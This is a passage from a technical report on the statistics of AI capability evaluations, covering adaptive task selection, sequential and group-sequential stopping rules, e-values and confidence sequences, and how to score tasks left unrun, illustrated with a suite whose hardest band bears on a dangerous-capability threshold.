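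Choosing tasks adaptively reduced the error further, to 4.8 points with five tasks, compared with 6.3 for five random ones. After 20 adaptive tasks, traces no longer reduced the error on SWE-bench Verified, which was 3.4 points with or without them.

Adaptive selection also requires a statistical model to interpret the results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the plain success rate on 20 adaptively chosen tasks differed from the full score by 13.2 points, compared with 7.3 for 20 random tasks. The adaptive tasks were not a fair sample of the benchmark, so their average didn't approach the full score as the test grew longer.

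Traces could be especially useful on very hard tasks, where one failed attempt may come much closer to a solution than another. But Johnson and Helm tested only predictions of total scores, and even their smallest error is larger than the two-point gap between the dangerous and harmless models in the example suite.

### If testing stops halfway

Evaluations often end early because money or time runs out, so task order affects what the evaluator can conclude. Suppose an evaluator stops after 20 of the 40 tasks in the example suite, and the model has performed as predicted. The table leaves out the prior so only the results count.

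| Order | Bands completed | Cost | Standard error of ability | Upper bound on band D from the curve | Upper bound from band D alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | A and B | $220 | 0.64 | 5.5% | none |
| Middle first | B and C | $1,700 | 0.54 | 4.7% | none |
| Hardest first | D and C | $11,500 | 0.82 | 7.2% | 26% if all ten fail |

Starting with the easiest tasks quickly shows whether the scaffold works and gives a rough idea of ability using very few resources. It also suits a discontinue rule, which ends a test after a run of failures. Starting in the middle is best for estimating ability and for ranking. Neither order gives direct evidence about band D, and their upper bounds of about 5% depend entirely on the curve.

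Starting with the hardest tasks gives the worst estimate of ability, but it is the only order that can reveal an unexpected success on band D by the halfway point. If the true success rate on band D is 10%, the chance of at least one success in the ten attempts is 65%. The resulting score can be a very misleading measure of general performance. Asgari and colleagues ran the SWE-bench Verified tasks that a language model had judged hardest. They found nearly twice as many failures as with random selection, but one version of the method misestimated the full score by 25.8 points.

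The comparison changes if the evaluator stops after spending half the money instead of running half the tasks. With $5,860, an evaluator who runs the easiest tasks first completes bands A to C and four tasks in band D. One who runs the hardest tasks first completes five tasks in band D and nothing else. Running the cheap tasks first means giving up only one result from band D, and the evaluator can use the 30 cheap results to check whether the test is working. However, an evaluator who starts with the easiest tasks may be satisfied with the ability estimate and stop before reaching band D.

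### Aiming at a threshold

If the question is whether a model has crossed a threshold, the evaluator can choose the tasks that best separate a model at the threshold from a harmless one. For each task, this means calculating how much evidence an attempt is expected to provide if the model is in fact harmless. The result depends on what the dangerous model would be like:

| Band | Expected evidence if the dangerous model follows the curve | Cost per deciban | Expected evidence if it is unusual only on long tasks |
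|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 decibans | $18 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 decibans | $20 | 0 |
| C | 1.1 decibans | $130 | 0 |
| D | 0.22 decibans | $4,500 | 0.22 decibans |

If the dangerous model follows the curve, bands B and C can reveal it at a small fraction of the cost, so skipping band D is the right choice even for a threshold decision. If it doesn't, the evaluator has to both change the selection rule and allow for a model that departs from the curve.

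Krumdick and colleagues use a rule that can do this. Their statistical model gives each AI model several abilities, and the rule, called V-optimality, chooses the question expected to do most to reduce uncertainty about a chosen set of targets. For a candidate task $x$ and targets $t$, the expected reduction is

$$\frac{w_x\sum_t \operatorname{Cov}(x,t)^2}{1+w_x\operatorname{Var}(x)},\qquad w_x=p_x(1-p_x)$$

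where the variance and covariance describe the evaluator's current uncertainty about the log-odds of success. A task scores highly if its result is uncertain and if that result would change the predictions for the targets. Krumdick and colleagues' targets were whole benchmarks, but an evaluator could use the tasks in band D.

Suppose success on band D depends on general ability plus a separate ability at long tasks, and the evaluator's prior for each has a variance of 1. Running bands A to C reduces the variance of general ability to 0.21 but leaves the variance of long-task ability at 1, so the total variance for band D is 1.21. Repeating bands A to C could never bring that total below 1, while one pass through band D would reduce it to about 0.98. If the stopping rule requires a variance below 1, the evaluator has to run band D. How much of it to run depends on how different the evaluator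 thinks long tasks might be from short ones, which can't be determined from results on short tasks.

Within band D, the most useful tasks are those that a dangerous model would have a good chance of solving and a harmless one would not. If a dangerous model would solve a particular task 30% of the time and a harmless one 3% of the time, a failure on it provides nearly four times as much evidence as an ordinary failure on band D, for the same $1,000. But tasks chosen this way are not a fair sample of the band, so the evaluator can't use the 26% upper bound for ten failures to describe the model's success rate on long tasks in general.

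## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

An evaluator who runs band D one task at a time has to decide after each result whether to pay for another. Spending another $1,000 looks wasteful after eight failures and may look unnecessary after two early successes. Sequential tests are rules for stopping partway that still limit the chance of a wrong conclusion. They can shorten testing a great deal when a model succeeds unexpectedly, but only a little when every attempt fails.

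### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

In a 5% test, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and announces an effect if it is below 5%. This limits false alarms to 5% only if the analyst looks once. Someone who checks after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 5% gets several chances to be fooled. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good:

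| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five looks at the data here give a false alarm 14% of the time, compared with 23% for five separate sets of data, because each look reuses all the earlier data and so the results tend to agree. The rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows, because the standardised difference between two equal treatments keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the end, mostly without a stopping rule.

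The problem is worse for automated tests, which can update after every result. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 poker evaluations in which the true effect was zero and checked an ordinary confidence interval continuously for up to 5,000 hands. The interval excluded zero in 61% of the evaluations, typically after about 59 hands.

An evaluator can make the same mistake on band D while using only correct formulas. If the number of attempts is fixed in advance, no successes in 29 attempts, one in 46, two in 61 or three in 76 would rule out a 10% rate. Suppose the evaluator plans 29 attempts, sees a success, extends the test to 46, and continues in this way up to 76. A model with a true rate of 10% then has a 10% chance of passing at one of the four looks, twice the intended 5%.

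### Wald's sequential test

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the standard solution during the Second World War and published it as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses by multiplying likelihood ratios as results arrive. For band D, with the higher rate on top,

$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid 10\%)}{P(x_i\mid 2\%)}$$

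where $x_i$ is the result of attempt $i$. The evaluator continues while $\Lambda_n$ lies between a lower boundary $B$ and an upper boundary $A$, decides for 10% on reaching $A$, and decides for 2% on reaching $B$.

The boundaries follow from the errors the evaluator will accept. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of deciding for 10% when the rate is 2%, and $\beta$ the chance of deciding for 2% when the rate is 10%. Every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least $A$ times as probable at the 10% rate as at the 2% rate. Adding up all such sequences gives $1-\beta\ge A\alpha$. The same argument at the lower boundary gives $\beta\le B(1-\alpha)$. Wald turned the inequalities into equalities:

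$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both errors set at 5%, $A$ is 19 and $B$ is 1/19. On a logarithmic scale the boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94. A failure moves the running total by ln(0.90/0.98), or −0.085, and a success moves it by ln 5, or +1.61. The evaluator can work out the whole rule before running anything:

| Successes so far | Decide for 10% if failures are at most | Decide for 2% when failures reach |
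|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 35 |
| 1 | | 54 |
| 2 | 3 | 73 |
| 3 | 22 | 92 |
| 4 | 41 | 111 |

The test ends on the high side if two of the first five attempts succeed. Ending on the low side takes 35 failures if there are no successes, and about 19 more failures for each success.

The total usually overshoots a boundary, so the actual error rates are lower than planned, about 3% for a harmless model and 4.9% for a dangerous one. The test takes about 55 attempts on average if the rate is 2% and about 38 if it is 10%, while a fixed plan with the same error limits needs 89. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with errors as small needs fewer attempts on average under either hypothesis.

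Their proof covers only the two rates that the test compares. If the true rate is 5%, the evidence from successes and the evidence from failures almost cancel out, so the test takes more than 70 attempts on average, and a single test can run indefinitely. An evaluator therefore needs to set a maximum number of attempts and add a third verdict, "undecided", for tests that reach it.

### When every attempt fails

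The savings differ greatly between the two sides, which the average does not show. After ten failures, the running total is −0.85, less than a third of the way to the lower boundary. One pass through band D can therefore end the test only at the upper boundary, and even a dangerous model has only an 11% chance of reaching it in that pass.

No stopping rule can do much better than Wald's test. A model with a 10% success rate has a 5.2% chance of failing 28 times in a row, so any rule that cleared models after 28 straight failures would break the 5% limit. Every rule therefore needs at least 29 attempts to clear a model, the same number as the earlier fixed-sample plan. Wald's test needs 35 because it can also clear a model that has succeeded once or twice. If all the attempts fail, checking the results after each one costs $35,000, compared with $29,000 for the fixed-sample plan.

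Running attempts one at a time is also slow. Ling and colleagues note that staged testing can take longer in real time even when it costs less. MirrorCode allows up to seven days per attempt, so 35 consecutive attempts could take eight months.

Evaluators may want to stop for futility, which means giving up because a success now looks unlikely. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* simulated this with success-or-failure outcomes. Stopping informally for futility kept false alarms below 5%, but the chance of detecting a real effect fell far below its 80% target. On band D, an evaluator who gives up after five failures would miss a dangerous model 59% of the time. Stopping for futility is a reasonable way to save money, but the result should be "not tested enough" rather than "incapable".

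### Looking in batches

Long tasks are easier to run in parallel than one at a time, so an evaluator may prefer to check the results only after each batch. Medical statisticians call this a group-sequential design. The evaluator fixes the number of checks and the total error rate in advance, then divides that error rate among the checks, so each check is stricter than an ordinary 5% test.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two best-known ways to divide it. Pocock's design requires the same standardised difference at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's requires a very large difference early and relaxes the requirement as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks with a total error of 5%, the p-value has to fall below these levels:

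| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.1% |

Pocock's design stops a trial sooner than O'Brien and Fleming's when the effect is large. But with O'Brien and Fleming's design, a trial that runs its full length is nearly as sensitive as one with a single analysis at the end.

Pocock uses a lymphoma trial to show how looking early makes it harder to declare a difference at the end. At the last of five analyses, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value was below the 5% threshold for a single planned test but above the 1.58% threshold for each of five analyses, and Pocock calls the result "interesting but inconclusive".

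These levels assume that results roughly follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when successes are as rare as in band D. The evaluator can calculate an exact plan instead. One such plan keeps the error at 5% and clears the model after 35 straight failures, or otherwise after 48 attempts with one success. A harmless model passes 76% of the time, the same as under the single-look plan of 46 attempts with at most one success. The two-look plan averages about 42 attempts, so the extra look saves about $4,000 of the single-look plan's $46,000 cost.

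Group-sequential plans depend on the evaluator keeping to the schedule. Klim McPherson, who gave doctors one of the first simple tables of corrected significance levels, also told them to specify the number and timing of looks in the trial protocol (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*). An evaluator who planned two looks and then finds money for a third needs a method that doesn't fix the schedule in advance.

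### E-values and confidence sequences

Such methods are called anytime-valid, because their error guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops. They are easiest to understand as betting. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the hypothesis they want to reject, which here is that the model succeeds at least 10% of the time. The odds are set so that, if the hypothesis is true, no bet makes money on average. If the $1 grows into a large sum, that is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

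*Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) gives the factor by which each result multiplies the fortune. Write $X_k=1$ for a success and $0$ for a failure, $\mu$ for the 10% rate, and $c_k$ for the share of the fortune at stake:

$$1-c_k+c_k\,\frac{1-X_k}{1-\mu}$$

A failure multiplies the fortune by $1+c_k/9$ and a success by $1-c_k$. The average factor is 1 at a 10% success rate and lower at any higher rate.

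The fortune at any point is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the fortune ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. Suppose a player had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20. A player who stopped there would average more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 from a $1 start, which is impossible when no bet makes money on average. The evaluator can therefore reject the 10% rate as soon as the fortune reaches $20, however often they check.

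The choice of stake determines how the test handles successes:

| Share staked | Effect of a failure | Effect of a success | Failures needed if there are no successes | Attempts needed with one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 1.11 | × 0 | 29 | never rejects |
| 80% | × 1.09 | × 0.2 | 36 | 56 |
| 50% | × 1.06 | × 0.5 | 56 | 70 |

Staking everything gives the same figure of 29 as the fixed-sample test, but one success permanently reduces the fortune to zero. Staking 80% gives the same factors as the likelihood ratio between 2% and 10%, so it closely resembles Wald's test. The evaluator can change the stake between attempts, even on a hunch, as long as they choose it before seeing the next result.

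E-values also let people continue one another's tests. Ten failures at an 80% stake turn $1 into $2.34. A second team could read that result, decide it was worth pursuing, run ten more attempts on new tasks, and multiply its e-value by the first team's. Ordinary p-values can't validly be combined this way, because the second team's decision depended on the first result. According to *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026), companies already use tests of this kind to decide whether to release software.

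A confidence sequence turns the test into a range of plausible success rates. The evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not yet reached $20. One simple version spreads the money evenly over all the alternatives from 0% to 100%. After $n$ straight failures, the average likelihood of the alternatives is $\int_0^1(1-q)^n\,dq=1/(n+1)$, so the upper bound is the $p$ that solves

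$$(1-p)^n=\frac{0.05}{n+1}$$

The fixed-sample formula has 0.05 on the right. Dividing it by $n+1$ allows for looking at any time, but loosens the bound. After ten failures the bound is 42% instead of 26%, and excluding a 10% rate takes 69 failures instead of 29. Betting more heavily on low success rates would reduce the difference, but no version could exclude a 10% rate with fewer than 29 failures.

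In the poker simulation from *AV-AIVAT*, one confidence sequence gave no false alarms. Another, which is valid only approximately and for large samples, had a false alarm rate of 10.4%, so the choice of method matters when tests are short.

### Savings on benchmarks of models

The best published savings come from benchmarks with thousands of questions that are cheap to run. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, replayed results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used Pocock's group-sequential method, starting with 600 questions and adding 100 at a time.

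Arviv and colleagues saved 80% of the cost by stopping when a model's score was known to within 2.5 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 1.5 points required about half the questions. When two models differed by more than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60%, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential method. Someone using the fixed sample would not know which comparisons needed more questions.

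Stopping at a target precision would be dangerous on band D. The textbook margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, and it equals zero when every attempt has failed. An automated rule using that formula would stop after the first failed attempt and report a success rate of exactly 0%. Arviv and colleagues avoid this by starting with hundreds of questions, but an evaluator with ten tasks needs an exact bound.

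Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, ask how a developer can tell whether an update improved a model, made it worse, or left its accuracy unchanged within a tolerance. Their method, SOLD, requires evidence for "no change", whereas ordinary tests treat it as the default when they find nothing. SOLD runs four bets at once, against the hypotheses that the change is above or below each end of the tolerance range, and concludes that the change is negligible only when two of them succeed. Each fortune has to reach $40 instead of $20 because up to two of the four hypotheses could be true, and either could be wrongly rejected. If the evidence runs out first, SOLD gives no verdict. This would be a sensible format for capability tests too, since it distinguishes "below the threshold" from "no successes yet".

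SOLD uses an AI judge's predictions to choose which answers a human should check. Neyman allocation, a common approach, mostly checks answers the judge is uncertain about and rarely checks confident ones. In simulations, it needed on average 6.49 times as many human labels as SOLD. In the hardest case, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743.

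Rare checks need large weights. If an evaluator checks one confident prediction in a hundred, each check has to stand for a hundred answers, and a single surprise would cause a huge loss. To avoid bankruptcy, the evaluator has to keep every bet small, so evidence accumulates slowly even if no surprise occurs. Zhou and colleagues therefore check each answer with a probability at least proportional to how far it could fall below the prediction, however unlikely such a shortfall is. The same reasoning applies to predicted failures when an evaluator uses forecasts in place of results for tasks they didn't run.

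### Tasks sorted by difficulty

Wald's test assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success before it runs. Starting with the easiest tasks violates this assumption and can make the test badly wrong. Suppose the evaluator of the example suite wants to know whether the model's overall success rate is 46%, as predicted, or 70%. If the test allows a 5% chance of error each way, eight straight successes are enough to decide for 70%. If the evaluator starts with band A, where the model succeeds 97% of the time, the test has a 97% chance of stopping within ten tasks and reporting 70%, even though the true rate is 46%. Starting with band D would cause the opposite error.

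Anytime-valid methods let the evaluator stop at any point, but they still require each result to be a fair draw from the population the claim covers, so they don't remove this problem.

The evaluator can fix this by shuffling all 40 tasks, so that the tasks run so far are always a random sample of the suite. But this means running some band D tasks early, when the evaluator may have hoped to stop before reaching that band. The evaluator can instead stratify, treating each band as a separate population, running its tasks in random order, and combining the bands' results with fixed weights. Turner and Grünwald (2023) built e-values and confidence sequences for this purpose in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*. With such a method, the evaluator can move between bands as results come in, as long as they choose each task's band before seeing its result.

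Stratifying shows how much precision the evaluator loses by skipping a band. Each band is a quarter of the example suite. If the evaluator never runs band D, that band's success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the interval for the overall score can never be narrower than 25 percentage points. Hait (2026) proves more generally, in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, that when an overall conclusion is assembled from separate intervals, its interval can shrink to zero width only if sampling continues in every group that counts towards it.

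Guarantees for every group require a lot of data. Hait compared two language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, by resampling published results. A median of 305 questions was enough to determine which model was better using only an interval for the average difference. Keeping valid intervals for all 57 subjects took between 23,985 and 30,385 questions, depending on how the average weighted the subjects. Hait deliberately used a cautious method to combine the 57 intervals, and notes that sharper methods exist when only the average matters.

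An evaluator with four bands faces a milder version of this. Dividing a 5% error equally among the bands leaves 1.25% for each, so a bet against the 10% rate has to reach $80. At an 80% stake, that takes 52 straight failures instead of 36. If the safety decision depends only on band D, the evaluator should say so in advance, assign the whole 5% to that band, and treat results from the other bands as descriptive only.

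Tasks within a band can still differ in difficulty. If one task in band D is solvable and the other nine are not, running the nine first produces nine failures in a row that provide very little evidence. Running the tasks within a band in random order, rather than in order of predicted difficulty, protects against this.

### Whether the stopping rule changes the evidence

All these corrections assume that the plan for stopping affects what the results mean. Many statisticians and philosophers reject this. Their standard example is a coin that lands heads nine times and tails three times. If the experimenter planned twelve tosses, the p-value for a fair coin is the chance of nine or more heads in twelve:

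$$\frac{220+66+12+1}{4096}=0.073$$

If the experimenter planned to stop at the third tail, it is the chance that the third tail takes at least twelve tosses, which requires at most two tails in the first eleven:

$$\frac{1+11+55}{2048}=0.033$$

At the 5% level, the same twelve tosses are significant under one plan and not under the other.

James Berger and Robert Wolpert argue in *The Likelihood Principle* that the plan should not matter. If the chance of heads is $\theta$, the probability of the result is $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the first plan and $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the second. The constants cancel in the ratio between any two values of $\theta$, so the tosses favour one value over the other by the same amount under both plans. The likelihood principle holds that such comparisons contain all the evidence the data provide about $\theta$. The statistician Allan Birnbaum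 derived it in 1962 from two more modest principles. One is that a summary containing all the relevant information is as good as the full data. The other is that if a coin flip decides which of two instruments to use, only the instrument used matters.

Supporters also find it strange that evidence should depend on what an experimenter would have done if the results had been different. Two collaborators might watch the same twelve tosses, one intending to stop at twelve and the other at the third tail. Their p-values would differ, even though they did and saw the same things.

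The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends the opposite view, called error statistics. It holds that a result supports a claim only if the method would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. An experimenter who keeps going until p is below 5% is certain to get there eventually, even with a fair coin, so such a result is not evidence that the coin is biased. Mayo replies to the puzzle about the collaborators that stopping rules are part of the procedure, not private thoughts, and that they determine how often it misleads. She also disputes Birnbaum's proof, arguing that it applies his second principle in a way that conflicts with the first.

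Likelihood supporters answer that continuing to sample can't guarantee strong evidence, in their sense, against a true hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, if a coin is fair, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever favours a particular rival by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, whatever the stopping rule. Mayo's side points out that this protection requires choosing the rival in advance. Someone who picks the best-fitting rival afterwards can be misled much more often, and so can a Bayesian who starts with a flat prior for an average and samples until the 95% interval excludes zero. Bayesians reply that anyone who thinks the effect might be exactly zero should give that possibility its own prior probability, which restores the protection.

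The dispute makes a practical difference on band D. Suppose the model's only success comes on its 29th attempt. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 15% if the evaluator planned 29 attempts, but 10% if the evaluator planned to stop at the first success. The likelihood ratio favours a success rate of 2% over one of 10% by 2.2 to 1 under either plan. An evaluator who names the two rates in advance and uses Wald's boundaries or a bet avoids most of the argument, because one side can then read the result as a likelihood ratio and the other can use the same number as a test with a controlled error rate.

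### Stopping for reasons outside the record

Both sides agree that the stopping rule matters when it depends on information missing from the recorded data. Write $x$ for the recorded results. The full likelihood is then

$$P(x\mid\theta)\;P(\text{stop here}\mid x,\theta)$$

If the decision to stop depends only on $x$, the second factor is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels. This condition holds for most ordinary reasons for stopping, such as reaching a boundary or using up a fixed budget. It does not hold when an evaluator watches an attempt in progress, sees that the agent is close to succeeding, and calls off the rest of the test.

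In the extreme case, the evaluator always cancels just before the first success and leaves the cancelled attempt out of the record. The record then contains only failures, however capable the model is, but a more capable model's record tends to be shorter. The probability of a record of exactly ten failures is $p(1-p)^{10}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. If we ignore the stopping rule, ten failures favour the 2% rate over the 10% rate by 2.3 to 1, but the extra factor of $p$ reverses this to 2.1 to 1 in favour of the 10% rate.

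A team could also do this less deliberately. It might stop testing because a colleague's informal run with a better scaffold has just solved one of the tasks, or drop a slow attempt because its transcript looks unusually promising and needs "further review". Under either the likelihood principle or error statistics, a reader would need to know this to interpret the remaining failures.

Evaluators could copy a reporting rule from medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, calls for an explanation of any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. One trial report it quotes describes a single planned interim analysis, after about half the participants had completed 28 days, and gives the significance levels for that analysis and the final one. For band D, the equivalent would be to report the planned number of attempts, the stopping boundaries,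 every look at the results, and a log of attempts started but not finished, with the reason for each.

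## Scoring tasks that were not run or not finished

When testing ends early, the evaluator has to decide how to treat the missing results before calculating a score. Suppose a model has solved ten tasks in band A of the example suite, seven in band B and one in band C, and the evaluator has not run band D. The overall score can be anywhere from 45% to 70%, depending on how the evaluator treats band D.

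### Four ways to treat a gap

| Treatment of band D | Overall score | Band D success rate | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failure | 45% | 0% | −0.10 |
| Drop the tasks | 60% | unknown | −0.05 |
| Use the predicted chance | 45.5% | 2% | −0.05 |
| Assume success | 70% | 100% | 2.4 |

The last column comes from the item response curve with a slope of 1, on which the model's predicted ability is zero.

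Scoring the tasks as failures keeps the total at 40 tasks for every model, so scores remain comparable. If the forecast is right, the overall score is only half a percentage point too low. But a reader who sees 0% for band D can't tell whether the ten failures were observed or assumed.

Dropping the tasks adds 15 points to the score. A model that had the same results on the other tasks but ran band D and failed all of it would get 45%, so dropping tasks rewards evaluators for skipping hard ones. Dropping them works much better for estimating ability, because the statistical model accounts for the difficulty of each task that was run and doesn't require the missing results. *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters When There Are Omitted Responses* (Lord, 1973) similarly concluded that omitted exam questions cannot properly be treated as wrong when estimating ability.

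Using the predicted chance means entering 0.02 for each task in band D. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018) report in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* that Lord suggested something similar for exams, giving an unanswered question the score a guess would earn on average, such as a quarter of a mark when there are four options. That quarter follows from the design of the question, but the 2% is the evaluator's own forecast, and entering it in the table makes it look like a finding. The ability estimate is the same as if the tasks were dropped, because a result that exactly matches its forecast doesn't move the estimate either way. But software that counts the ten entries as real results will report a standard error that is too small.

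Assuming success gives an absurd estimate, but a useful upper limit.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski argued that analysts with missing data should first work out what the data show without any assumptions about the missing part. Here that means calculating the score twice, once with every missing result as a failure and once with every one as a success. If $s$ is the number of successes, $m$ the number of missing results and $N$ the size of the suite, then

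$$\frac{s}{N}\le \text{score}\le\frac{s+m}{N}$$

The width of this range is $m/N$, the share of the suite that the evaluator skipped.

Manski then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each one narrows the range. He warns that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

| Assumption about band D | Band D success rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 45–70% |
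| No easier than band C, allowing for chance in band C's results | 0–39% | 45–55% |
| No easier than band C, whose true rate is exactly the observed 10% | 0–10% | 45–47.5% |
| Follows the same curve as bands A to C | up to 4.4% | up to 46.1% |

Even under the second row's assumption, which seems safe, the success rate on band D could be almost four times the 10% that would require safeguards. The assumption can also be false, as when GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on FrontierCyber's hard challenges than on its easy ones. Only the last row puts the rate clearly below 10%, and it relies entirely on the curve. If an evaluator publishes all four rows, sceptical readers can choose the strongest assumption they are willing to accept.

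The bounds also show when a ranking depends on the missing results. If a second model ran all 40 tasks and scored 50%, its score would fall inside the first model's range of 45% to 70%, so the evaluator could not rank the two without assuming something about band D.

### When an omission can be ignored

Whether dropping a task biases the estimate of ability depends on why the evaluator skipped it. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard classification in 1976. Write $Y$ for all the results the model would have produced, $Y_{\text{obs}}$ for the ones the evaluator recorded, $Y_{\text{mis}}$ for the rest, and $M$ for the record of which results are missing. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* gives the definitions in this notation:

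| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | $P(M\mid Y)=P(M)$ | The evaluator draws lots to decide which tasks to skip |
| Missing at random | $P(M\mid Y)=P(M\mid Y_{\text{obs}})$ | The evaluator skips band D because the model failed nine tasks in band C |
| Missing not at random | $M$ depends on $Y_{\text{mis}}$ | The evaluator skips tasks that the model failed in an unrecorded trial |

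Results are "missing at random" if anyone with the recorded results could work out how likely each task was to be skipped, without knowing the missing results. The name is misleading, since a rule for skipping tasks can meet this requirement and be completely deterministic.

The probability of the recorded results and the gaps together, for a model of ability $\theta$, is a sum over everything the missing results might have been:

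$$P(Y_{\text{obs}},M\mid\theta)=\sum_{Y_{\text{mis}}}P(Y_{\text{obs}},Y_{\text{mis}}\mid\theta)\,P(M\mid Y_{\text{obs}},Y_{\text{mis}})$$

If the last factor depends only on $Y_{\text{obs}}$, it comes out of the sum:

$$P(Y_{\text{obs}},M\mid\theta)=P(M\mid Y_{\text{obs}})\,P(Y_{\text{obs}}\mid\theta)$$

The first factor doesn't contain $\theta$, so it cancels, just as a stopping rule that depends only on recorded results does. Statisticians call such an omission ignorable, meaning the analyst can leave it out of the statistical model without biasing the estimate. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, examined the main ways exam results go missing, including time limits, omitted answers and adaptive tests. They showed that adaptive selection is ignorable because the choice of each question depends only on the answers already recorded. The adaptive rules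 for the example suite meet the same condition.

Skipping tasks on an unrecorded hunch can bias the estimate of a model's ability. Suppose a model has a 28% chance of solving each of five band C tasks and a 2% chance of solving each of the other five, for an average of 15%. An evaluator who knows the model's weaknesses runs only the first five, to save money. The record then shows a success rate of about 28%, with no sign that these tasks were the easier half for this model. An ability estimate from that band alone would be 0.8 units too high. If the evaluator had instead skipped tasks that looked promising, the estimate would be too low.

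Writing the hunch down before testing lets the analysis take it into account. *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, by Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, explains how to do this in exams. An analyst can ignore item selection based on answers within the test, but if the selection used outside information, such as a student's level of education, the analysis has to include that information.

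Evaluators face the second kind if they run band D only on models that developers describe as their flagships. A statistical model that assumes all AI models come from one population will then tend to underestimate both the flagships' ability and the difficulty of band D. Jewsbury and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation of 60,000 test takers, and removed it by giving each group its own distribution of ability. But separate groups aren't a safe default, because they introduced a bias when the simulated test chose questions based on earlier answers.

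Ignorability protects only the estimate of ability from bands A to C. The prediction for band D still depends on the curve.

### Tasks with some attempts missing

Gaps can also appear within a task, when an evaluator stops before making all the planned attempts. Suppose an evaluator plans six attempts at each task but stops if the first two fail. Half the tasks in the suite have a 50% chance of success on each attempt and the other half are impossible, so the true average success rate is 25%.

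Averaging the tasks' individual success rates gives 21%, because the rule abandons a quarter of the solvable tasks after two unlucky failures, which then score 0%. Their score is the same whether the evaluator writes 0 out of 2 or 0 out of 6. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives 36%, because the impossible tasks receive fewer attempts and so less weight. The decision to stop depends only on recorded results, so it is ignorable, but the evaluator can't make proper use of that with either simple average. That requires a model such as the beta-binomial, in which 0 out of 2 is weaker evidence than 0 out of 6.

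### Tests that end after a run of failures

Psychologists have long scored predicted failures as zero. Many intelligence tests, including the Stanford-Binet and Kaufman tests, present questions in order of difficulty, stop after a certain number of consecutive errors, and score the remaining questions as wrong. This procedure, called a discontinue rule, saves time and spares people a long series of questions they can't answer.

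*Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests* (Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken, 2025) traces the practice to the Guttman scale, on which anyone who fails a question also fails every harder one. If a test fit this scale perfectly, it could stop at the first error without losing any information. But people sometimes miss easy questions and know the answers to hard ones, so test designers allow a few errors before stopping. One part of the main Wechsler test for children stops after two consecutive errors, and another after three.

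Chen and colleagues measured how a stricter stopping rule would affect scores on a vocabulary test of 144 questions, arranged in blocks of 12. The test ordinarily stops after a block with eight or more errors. They rescored the results of 209 six-year-olds as if it had stopped after four errors in a block. The median length fell by a third, from 108 questions to 72, but the children's scores fell by a median of 15 points and by as many as 39. The children had therefore answered roughly two in five of the deleted questions correctly, compared with the one in four expected from guessing among four pictures.

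This method can only assess rules stricter than the one used to collect the data. Chen and colleagues could not find out what the ordinary rule had missed, because nobody had asked the questions after its stopping point. Similarly, an evaluator who has never run band D cannot find out what skipping it misses.

Test publishers have also judged their stopping rules by criteria that suit ranking people better than detecting rare successes. For the current Wechsler test, the publisher required that the rule keep a rank correlation of at least 0.98, change fewer than 5% of total scores, and alter the average score by no more than two points. For one part of the previous edition, the rule stopped the test where fewer than 2% of children went on to pass any more questions. By that standard, ending a test before band D would look reasonable.

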